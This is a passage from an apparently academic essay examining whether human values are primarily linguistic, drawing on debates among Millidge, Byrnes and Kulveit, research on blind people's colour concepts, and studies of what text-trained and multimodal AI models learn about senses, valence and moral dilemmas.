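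Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that evolution also influences people through what they notice. Week-old babies fixate on faces long before they have any practical use for tracking them. An adult's picture of the world may represent some options so much better than others that the others never come up, like the explosion in Pope's burning building. Millidge agreed that evolution directs attention, but didn't think this mattered much to his argument. He thought it mainly speeds up learning, and that a system without this guidance would learn about faces anyway.

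Kulveit also disputed Millidge's claim that many people, when asked, want to bring more of their instinctive and habitual behaviour under explicit planning. He didn't think this was much evidence of anything, and guessed that many people would rather be more spontaneous and instinctive. Byrnes offered a less flattering explanation. Quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, he said that people intend to study Swahili but never do, because thinking about studying it feels rewarding and studying it doesn't. He suspected that people's wishes about their own desires look so tidy because most of them come from the drive for status. Neither side can settle this by asking people, because the answers come from the part of the mind that plans and talks.

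Millidge replied that he didn't know whether the wish for more planning would survive reflection, or whether his central claim that values are primarily linguistic would. He added that methods based on the theory would suit near-term AI systems but not ones that rapidly improve themselves. His uncertainty matters for Irving's programme, which aims at answers people endorse after reflection, because people might decide after enough thought to give their verbal values less authority.

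Byrnes saw no reason to give words a special place. People can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, some struggle to say what they value, and inner speech seems to play a bigger part in some lives than in others. Millidge replied, in his largest concession, that by "linguistic" he meant abstract representations in the cortex, not literal words. He thinks these representations mostly line up with language and owe much of their shape to it. This makes the theory more plausible but less useful to someone who thinks language is a privileged modality, because text can capture such values only where the concepts and words line up. Byrnes, in turn, was open to the idea that linguistic concepts are enough to point a language model at the right things, whatever human values consist of.

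### Later versions and possible tests

Millidge has since kept the main claim and said more about innate drives. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) describes affection, curiosity, anger and envy as the generators of human values, and finds versions of them in many other animals. Societies build on these drives to create abstract, verbal values such as charity, honour and justice, which help large groups cooperate. Each generation refines these values, until philosophers arrive at theories like utilitarianism. Because people are born without them, a society has to teach them, so they must appear in its writing. Millidge says that language models understand them extremely well. He thinks aligning AI with these values is much easier than aligning it with an innate reward function, which would require understanding how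 the dopamine system works.

This is a good argument about public norms, since a rule against stealing is useless if newcomers can't learn it. But the argument gives no reason to expect that private tastes can be learned the same way. The sister's dislike of strip lights doesn't help anyone cooperate, so nobody has bothered to teach it. Millidge accepts a limit like this when he says that people mostly want AI to share their cooperative values, rather than the selfish motives they often act on.

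Byrnes has continued to work on innate drives and now argues for one he calls "Approval Reward", which makes other people's approval rewarding in itself. He thinks it underlies both norm enforcement and the pursuit of status.

Both sides expect people in different cultures to seek status in different ways and hungry people to think about food, so many obvious observations would not separate them. They disagree about how much measurements of the body and of innate drives would help predict a person's choices once researchers know what she says about her values. To test this, researchers could interview several hundred well-fed adults at length, then record their hormone levels, their heart rates and the strength of their responses to praise. Later they could offer the same people real choices that require a sacrifice, such as giving up a weekend to volunteer. If Kulveit and Byrnes are right,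 the extra records should improve predictions based on the interviews, whereas Millidge's theory implies that they should add little except where need or temptation is strong.

Another experiment could test whether the spread of valence between concepts affects behaviour. Researchers would repeatedly pair an unfamiliar charity with words participants already like, without describing its work, and see whether participants later donate their own money to it. If the pairing changed only what people said about the charity, that would count against Millidge's mechanism. A positive result would not refute Byrnes, who also thinks feelings can spread between related concepts.

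People who lose their language, discussed in a later section, seem to offer a more direct test. If people do their deliberate valuing in words, losing the words should disturb what they care about. But if a woman lost her language and kept her old loyalties, Millidge could fall back on the looser meaning of "linguistic" and reply that her abstract concepts had survived. To make this a real test, he would have to state beforehand which values depend on words.

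## What blind and deafblind people know about colour

Millidge's theory implies that people can acquire a concept from what others say, even if their own senses never supplied it. Colour is a good test because someone born blind can't hear, touch or smell whether a tomato is red, so she must have learned almost everything she knows about its colour through language.

### Keller's colours and Kish's clicks

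In *Do large language models understand us?*, Agüera y Arcas used the experience of two people to argue that no single sense is essential to a concept. One of them, Daniel Kish, is blind and navigates by making clicks and listening to the echoes. He describes the result as flashes of fuzzy three-dimensional geometry, in which density and texture are a little like colour. Kish says that people who navigate this way use the brain's visual system, and Agüera y Arcas is willing to call this seeing, without quotation marks.

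The deafblind writer Helen Keller described her own colour scheme in a 1929 magazine article. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She had two reds, one for warm blood in a healthy body and the other for hell and hate. Agüera y Arcas argues that she could have connected colours to what she could sense only through language and metaphor.

Kish replaced one sense with another, so we can learn little about language from his case. He could use echoes to locate the walls of a room even if nobody had ever described one to him. Keller's case is more relevant, but less clear-cut than it looks. She lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, so she had seen colours, though she probably didn't remember them. She also based her ideas of colour partly on the senses she still had. Other people had to tell her that cheeks are pink, but she knew from touch what a cheek was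 like.

Agüera y Arcas applied Keller's account to LaMDA, a Google chatbot that could associate red with passion, danger and embarrassed faces. He thought her account should give pause to anyone who was sure LaMDA couldn't understand redness. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the comparison. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she accuses him of appropriating disabled people's experiences to make AI seem human. She argues that he can't show that language models are like people, with inner lives and relationships. In her view the analogy also dehumanises blind and deafblind people, because it uses their disability to liken them to something plainly not human.

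Bender's reply doesn't refute the claim about Keller, who clearly had some concept of red. But anyone who extends that claim to a machine has to show that the machine shares whatever made Keller's learning possible. Bender stresses that children learn language by interacting with other people, while a language model receives only strings of text. Keller also had touch, taste and smell, could feel her own body and remembered her life. Agüera y Arcas himself imagined a closer human counterpart to LaMDA, a person who has read enormously but has none of the five senses, no feeling of her own body and no memory of her life.

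In the most famous story about Helen Keller, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" on her palm while Keller felt a "wonderful cool something" flowing over her hand. Keller was connecting a word to a sensation, not just to other words. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) retells the story in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* to argue that robots will need touch as well as text, but it also suggests how Keller could have formed her ideas of colour. Once she had learned words such as "warm" and "cheek" through touch, she could use them to make sense of "red" and "pink".

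### What people born blind learn from talk

Keller's article can't show whether her ideas of red and pink resembled other people's. Experiments can make this kind of comparison, and most of them involve people born blind, who have no early experience of seeing colour to draw on.

Researchers can ask people how alike various colours are, then use the answers to draw a map with similar colours close together. *Colour envisioned* (Saysani, Corballis and Corballis, 2018) compared blind and sighted people's concepts of colour. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites that study among the evidence that the two groups largely agree about which colours are similar. Blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, they also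 know that people arrange colours in a circle. The philosopher John Locke was too pessimistic when he supposed that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be a texture.

Blind people also learn to associate colours with other qualities, such as temperature and weight. Sighted people associate red with heat and blue with cold, and Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people born blind make very similar associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age also thought red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. Language seems to be enough to produce the association, though sight seems to strengthen it.

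### What they work out for themselves

People born blind don't get all their knowledge of appearances from descriptions. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts, so a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

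They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The score is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the descriptions are the same.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, and no blind participant sorted the colours as a typical sighted person did. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, the groups should have agreed most about colour, because sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two, such as "white" or "pink", while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent.

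Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a pigeon is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is grey. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had the most different shape, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf and 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and more than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with a fifth of the sighted participants.

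This supports the existing-text version of the sufficiency claim, because it shows that people can learn things from language that no one has put into words. For example, a reader can work out what a pigeon looks like from facts about birds. But readers can't infer features that don't follow from anything else they know, and many private tastes are probably like that. A stranger who knew the sister's age and job couldn't work out that she hates strip lights.

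Two letters to the journal that had published the study differed on how much language helps. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019) that people can learn about appearances from the way words occur together. If "yellow" and "ripe" both turn up near "banana", a listener may connect yellow with ripeness without anyone telling her so. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis took the view stated in the title of their letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019). Both letters could be right if everyday talk reveals a good deal about appearances in general but little about the colours of animals. Text does contain those colours, since AI models trained on it can name the colour even of an aardvark, but they train on more text than anyone could read.

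Kim and Bedny returned to colour in a 2021 study, asking 20 blind and 19 sighted participants how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars might well not. The groups also gave almost the same answers about unfamiliar objects that an imagined explorer found on a remote island, so they could not simply have been repeating facts they had heard. Emma Barratt, reporting the study for the British Psychological Society, wrote that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

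Blind participants were much less reliable on the colours of particular things. According to Hauptman and colleagues, only half of them called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas every sighted participant did. But mistakes about colour can come with sensible reasoning. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat. A friend could correct that mistake in one sentence.

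Hauptman and colleagues then looked at how people use knowledge of other people's purposes. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various manufactured objects would have, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. On average, a blind participant's guesses correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. In both groups, the guesses closely followed other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

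The participants had never seen a colour, but they had worked out things people care about in colour, such as what publishers want from it and what children like about it.

### What stays different

Some differences between blind and sighted people remain even when blind people know the facts about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

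A similar difference appears in free descriptions. In 2013, Lenci and colleagues asked 22 Italians born blind and 26 sighted Italians to describe the meaning of each of a series of words for one minute. The blind participants mentioned fewer properties perceived with the senses, and seemed to rely more on associated objects and events. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts to measure how unpredictably people moved from one property to the next. It reports that blind people's descriptions were especially unpredictable for visually striking things such as penguins. However, its formula counts a step as large if it is at or above the median for that person's own list, so about half the steps in any list count as large. In all but the shortest lists, the unpredictability score is then near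 its maximum whatever the person said, which makes the reported differences hard to interpret.

Blind people also seem to know less about fine distinctions. In the animal study, blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. Kim and colleagues point out that size and colour vary continuously, while words divide them into a few broad categories. For example, cherries and raspberries are both called red, but sighted people know that their reds differ.

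Brain scans show another difference between blind and sighted people. *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one form that appears to come from language and another that appears to come from seeing. As Toro-Hernández and colleagues summarise the results, some brain regions responded to language about colour in both groups, and others responded only in the sighted. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from monkeys that an animal can know the colours of objects without language.

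Bottini and colleagues found in 2020 that sighted people used visual areas of the brain more than blind people did when judging colours, even when the two groups performed equally well. It isn't obvious that this extra activity affects anything people decide. If it never changes a judgement, it doesn't matter under the tolerance version of the claim.

Colour is more than an abstract idea to blind people, although *Consensus Paper* says otherwise. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared blind people's brain responses to words such as "rainbow", "rain" and "justice". *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 paper that summarises the work, says that responses to things blind people cannot perceive differed both from responses to abstract ideas and from responses to things they can perceive.

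### Enjoying a sunset

None of these studies of colour measured what participants enjoy or how well they can predict what others will enjoy. So the studies don't show whether the remaining differences affect anything people care about.

A woman born blind can know that a sunset turns the sky red and orange, that it doesn't last long and that people stop talking to watch. If her husband can see, she can guess that he would like a table on the west side of the terrace, and book one. She may love the evening too, for the cooling air, the birds and the company. Keller called the outdoors her greatest enjoyment, and wrote that God had put much of his work there "in raised print". But the blind woman would not know what it is like to see the colours. Philosophers have argued over a similar gap in the case of Mary, an imaginary colour scientist discussed in a later section.

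This gap counts against the sufficiency claim if it leads her to misjudge what somebody wants, which is most likely when the choice is between similar colours. Suppose her husband is painting the hall and tells her that one red is cheerful and another is harsh. She knows what he thinks of those two reds, but she has little basis for predicting what he will think of a third. A sighted friend who heard the same remarks could look at all three and make a reasonable guess.

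Researchers could give blind and sighted people the same written descriptions of several rooms and the same interview with a stranger, then ask them which room the stranger would choose. If the sighted people predicted no better, their visual experience would have added nothing for that sort of choice. If they predicted better, that would suggest readers need some visual experience to get everything they can from the words.

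Colour can also matter to people who don't enjoy it. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a man born blind who wants his shirt to match his trousers. People judge one another's tastes and personalities partly by such choices, so he has a reason to care about colours he will never see. He can learn most of what he needs from words, because his concern is how other people react.

The nearest evidence on feelings comes from *Embodied language of emotions*, a 2023 study of how people connect emotions with parts of the body. The answers of sighted people, people born blind, people who had lost their sight later and people with impaired vision all correlated with one another at above 0.79. The researchers also tried to predict the answers from how emotion words and body words occur together in Italian text. Those predictions correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people born blind and at 0.29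 with those of sighted people. The answers of people born blind followed the language slightly more closely, but the text statistics still accounted for only about 14% of the variation in them. A better language model might explain more, but shared bodily experience, such as feeling one's heart pound when afraid, is another obvious source of agreement.

### Every participant had other senses

The same is true of everyone in this section. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) notes that blind people can touch and hear, which gives them a richer experience of the physical world than language models have.

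The mathematics of the first section shows how much this limits the evidence. Think of a blind person as an observer who is trying to learn what somebody else cares about, V, from that person's words, L. Let S stand for what sight would add, and T for what she gets from touch, her other senses and life in a body. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(V; S, T | L) = I(V; T | L) + I(V; S | L, T).

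Language suffices only if the left-hand side is zero. Studies of blind people provide evidence about the last term, which is what sight adds for someone who already has language and her other senses. That term could be zero even if I(V; T | L) is large. For example, a blind woman may understand perfectly why her husband wants to sit by the fire, partly because she has been cold herself.

To measure the other term, researchers would need a learner who had language but no senses. No child could learn to speak without any senses, so the closest available learners are AI models trained only on text.

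## What AI models trained on text learn about the senses and about values

A text-trained model has never tasted salt, so anything it gets right about the taste of salt must have come from words.

If such a model predicts people's judgements well, the information was in the text, but if it predicts them badly, either the text may lack the information or the model may have failed to extract it. Text also captures only part of language. In *A blind spot for large language models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) point out that a model receives words as numbers, without the sounds of their syllables or the shapes of their letters. They use this to explain why ChatGPT had trouble with palindromes at the time.

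### Notes, colours and tastes

A text-trained model can't look at two colours, but researchers can describe them to it and ask how similar they are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They identified each colour by the hex code web designers use (pure red is #FF0000). Each prompt gave three examples of similarity ratings from human data and then a new pair to rate between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements of the same pairs.

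| Judgement | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Four of the six judgements concern hearing, despite the paper's title. The score for consonants is low partly because people's judgements were inconsistent, with two halves of the human sample correlating at only 0.46. This correlation gives a rough idea of the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that inconsistency. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did as well as people on consonants and pitch. That is slightly generous, because half a sample is noisier than the whole, so a perfect predictor would have scored above 0.46 against the full data.

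The colour result is less impressive than it looks, because a hex code lists the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. A short program with no language could use those amounts to work out which colours are close, so a high score based on them reveals little about what people's talk conveys. The result for pitch is better evidence. The models rated notes an octave apart as more similar than notes slightly closer in frequency, as Western listeners do. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which a deaf person could learn about by studying music theory.

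GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, had no special advantage with colour. It beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 on colour and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute its lead to better training on text. They compared the models only with averages across people, which hide individual differences such as one person's strong dislike of bitter drinks.

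### Ratings of four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, avoided the problem with hex codes by using ordinary words. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features that people had already rated. Seven features were non-sensory, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the torso. Some early answers were disclaimers that the model had no body, so the researchers changed the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing.

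People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers didn't expect perfect agreement. They correlated each person's ratings with other people's, and each model's ratings with each person's. A model passed the test for a feature unless there was good evidence that its ratings matched people's less closely than people's ratings matched each other's.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | All four models |
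|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 1.4 standard deviations on sight, 2.3 on smell and 2.8 on taste. On valence, it agreed with individual people more than they agreed with one another, and its average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90.

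In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at how the ratings arranged words relative to each other. For example, people's ratings as a whole put pasta nearer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both smell. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but 0.21 lower on motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on movement because people seldom write about it, or because learning about it requires a body.

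Valence, or how pleasant something feels, matters most for the question of what people care about, and text conveys it well. A model can misjudge how much people experience a rose through smell and still predict that they will like getting one. But GPT-3.5 also fell 1.8 standard deviations short on sensations inside the body, which Kulveit thinks supply much of the reward behind human values. Knowing that nearly everyone rates "holiday" as pleasant also doesn't help anyone choose between Norway and Spain for a particular couple.

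Adding images seemed to help. The more closely a feature was linked to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its use of images. Its gap on taste fell from 2.8 standard deviations to almost nothing, though pictures don't convey taste. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it failed on all six senses. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They count this as support for their conclusion because DeepSeek-V3 still struggled with finer sensory and motor features, but it also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement they credit to images.

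### Do pictures and captions lead to the same place?

Researchers can also compare models trained only on text with models trained only on images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as such models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. A photograph of a lighthouse and the caption "a lighthouse at dusk" both derive from one scene, so a good enough model of either kind should recover the structure of that scene. If the hypothesis is right, it may hardly matter which modality a model learns from, and developers might as well use text because it is convenient.

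A model converts each input into a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. The numbers in one model don't correspond to those in another, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture i, they found the k pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the k captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the proportion of neighbours that match:

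s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues set k to 10 and averaged the scores. If three of the lighthouse's ten nearest pictures have captions that are also among its ten nearest, the lighthouse scores 0.3. Random choices would score about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

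They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Two pictures then occur near each other in time exactly as often as their captions do. A common kind of training leads a model to measure the similarity of two inputs, a and b, as

K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

give or take a constant. P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. Pictures and captions have the same probabilities in this imaginary world, so models of each arrive at the same similarities.

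In the real world, "a dog in a park" fits thousands of photographs, so the proof no longer applies. Denser captions raise alignment because a longer description fits fewer pictures, which brings each caption closer to matching only one. Huh and colleagues tested this by using a language model to shorten very detailed captions. The more detail a caption kept, the more closely the language and vision models aligned.

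"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" raises the main objection to its own argument, asking whether language can really describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. Pictures have gaps too, since no photograph plainly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper suggests that alignment between vision and language models is limited by how much information the images and text share, and by the capacity of the models. It says this limit "might or might not be practically important".

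The sufficiency claim depends entirely on what lies beyond the cap. The alignment score measures what pictures and words have in common, whereas I(V; X | L) depends on what pictures reveal and words don't. Vision and language models could align closely on every lighthouse on Wikipedia even if the sister squinted under strip lights in all her photographs and never mentioned it.

### Bigger collections and better captions

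A collection of a thousand pictures may contain only a few cars. A vision model and a language model will both match a car with the other cars, because nothing else is close. Among millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. This suggests that vision and language models group items into similar broad categories but differ much more in the finer distinctions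 they make.

Longer captions didn't close the gap: agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, although some ran to 500. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise details, and not simply from details that the captions omit. This does only limited damage to the sufficiency claim, because two models can organise the same information differently, and someone who knows how each is organised can retrieve all of it from either.

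Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, offered a partial defence in November. Koepke and colleagues had found that as newer language models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, they no longer agreed more closely with vision models. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement did rise with test scores when the captions were good. With detailed captions written by people, alignment between the two kinds of model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.26 for short machine-written captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. With good captions, alignment between vision and language models was above 0.3, but pairs of models from the same modality reached about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues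 measured alignment on 1,024 pictures at a time, so their scores concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

Alignment remains hard to measure. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that language models vary in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which models appear best aligned. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that modalities share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation as implausible metaphysics.

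Some of that structure appears only with the right prompt. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" brought its representations closer to those of vision or audio models. The prompt contained no pictures or sound, so any structure it brought out must have come from text.

Models that take images may also handle them in a way that favours text. Developers often build such a model by connecting a vision component to a finished language model. In *The Dominance of Text Space*, presented at the language-processing conference ACL, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that the two parts do not adapt to each other. They hypothesise that the language model's representations are rigid and that good training projects visual features onto them. If so, a model may gain little from pictures because it keeps only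 what fits distinctions it learned from text. A small gain would then be poor evidence that the pictures contained little information.

In their September review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why a model might learn structure from text and still miss something. They compare a word to an index in a codebook that speaker and listener share. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn that "scarlet" is close to "crimson". The content of each entry comes from the listener's senses, and a model without senses can only infer it from neighbouring entries. Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model should use language to exchange information with people but represent things internally in some other form. They accept that this would make the model harder for people to audit.

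### Chalmers and the floating man

Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the mind that wasn't first in the senses. If that is true, a model without senses can't think. The philosopher David Chalmers argued against this view in a 2023 debate at New York University. His slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), start from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. The man senses nothing, but he would still affirm that he exists. Others have added that he could do mathematics and logic, and form hypotheses about an outside world.

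Chalmers concludes that thinking in general doesn't require senses, although some kinds of understanding do. The floating man could have only a partial grasp of redness or of how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers thinks the same is true of a language model.

He also had an empirical argument. If sensing raised thought to a new level, models trained on both images and text should beat models trained only on text, even on tasks that involve only text. In 2023 they did slightly better only some of the time. A writer who had hoped for such gains complained in a 2026 blog post, *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, that adding vision often makes a model's reasoning in text worse.

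The best reply is that people who had senses wrote nearly everything that language models learned from, while the floating man has no such text to learn from. So the models' success doesn't show that thought could arise without sensing. It may show only that people have recorded so much of what they sense that adding pictures contributes little. Avicenna also makes the man fully formed, which presumably gives him concepts already, but the dispute is about how anyone acquires them. Xie and Alanwar recall a comparison by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Trott argues in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if people understand words by simulating bodily experience, then language models do something else.

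This reply weakens Chalmers's argument more than it weakens the sufficiency claim. Someone who thinks language is enough can accept that words get their meaning from the senses, as long as the words convey what matters to a reader. Chalmers also says that models don't need senses for "good enough performance on cognitive tasks", which is close to the tolerance version of the claim. The argument doesn't settle whether knowing what a person cares about is more like logic or more like riding a bicycle.

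### Thinking of justice

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares what models and people associate with abstract concepts such as justice, which might seem easy to learn from text because nobody can see or touch them. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four groups: sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word association. For each group, they checked whether models and people gave that kind of answer for the same nouns.

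The models mostly didn't match people. No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned fewer feelings. Larger models weren't reliably better, and taking images into account didn't close the gap.

When the researchers instead asked for ratings on named features, such as how strongly a word relates to the senses, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement. Chlapanis and colleagues infer that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. An assistant that helps a widow sell her house might therefore discuss tax and estate agents but never mention grief, although it could predict her grief if she asked. That would be a serious failing, but a lack of information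 in text wouldn't be the cause. A model can also recognise what people would consider unjust without associating justice with the same things they do.

### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

Many models that learned about values mainly from text now also accept pictures. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models make the same moral judgements from pictures as from text. Six models were given the same dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model read a short description. In the second, it received a picture in the style of a sandbox video game, with the dilemma written on it. In the third, it described the picture and copied out the writing, then decided from its own notes.

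One set of dilemmas varied how many people would live and die if the model chose to act. In text, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With pictures, it acted 30 to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an open research model, rarely acted in text and almost always did with pictures. When the models worked from their own notes on these dilemmas, they mostly decided as they had in text, so the extra detail in the scenes wasn't the main cause of the difference between text and pictures.

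Pictures changed other judgements too. In text, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals and children over adults, but with pictures these preferences nearly disappeared. Most of the models also became more willing to act when they themselves would benefit. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was steadier on several tests, and the larger of two Qwen models was steadier than the smaller. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that better training could solve the problem. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

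The researchers suggest that safety training has concentrated on text and so has less influence on how a model responds to pictures. That is a problem for developers, but the experiment doesn't show that words left out anything about values, because the writing on each picture stated the dilemma and every model could copy such writing with over 95% accuracy. Like Millidge's historian of nationalism, a model can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it. A judgement that stays the same across text and pictures also isn't always correct, since people too may judge differently when they can see who will be hurt.

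A harder test for language would use cases where the picture shows something morally important that the words omit. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses a dataset of 2,566 image-text pairs that makes such a test possible, because each pair is labeled by whether the wrongdoing appears mainly in the text or in the image.

### Robots that must choose

A robot can make more kinds of mistakes than a chatbot. In the formula for G, the value of extra data, the decision-maker picks the best available action, so G depends on which actions are available. A gap in what a machine knows about someone may do little harm if the machine can only write sentences she can ignore, but it could matter a great deal if the machine can throw away her letters.

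*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models that robotics researchers use for planning. Each test gave a model a realistic picture of a home from a robot's point of view, a few lines of background and a list of possible actions. In one scene, water covers a hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor or comfort her. Across more than 8,700 scenes, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a value that conflicted with its usual preference, it chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

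The models failed to follow their instructions even though these were in plain words. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' trouble recognising which action served the value, and partly to their tendency to pick the default choice. But the benchmark can't show what real householders want, because image software made the pictures and language models wrote the residents' reactions from which the researchers extracted the values. The models were therefore tested against guesses, learned largely from text, about what people would say.

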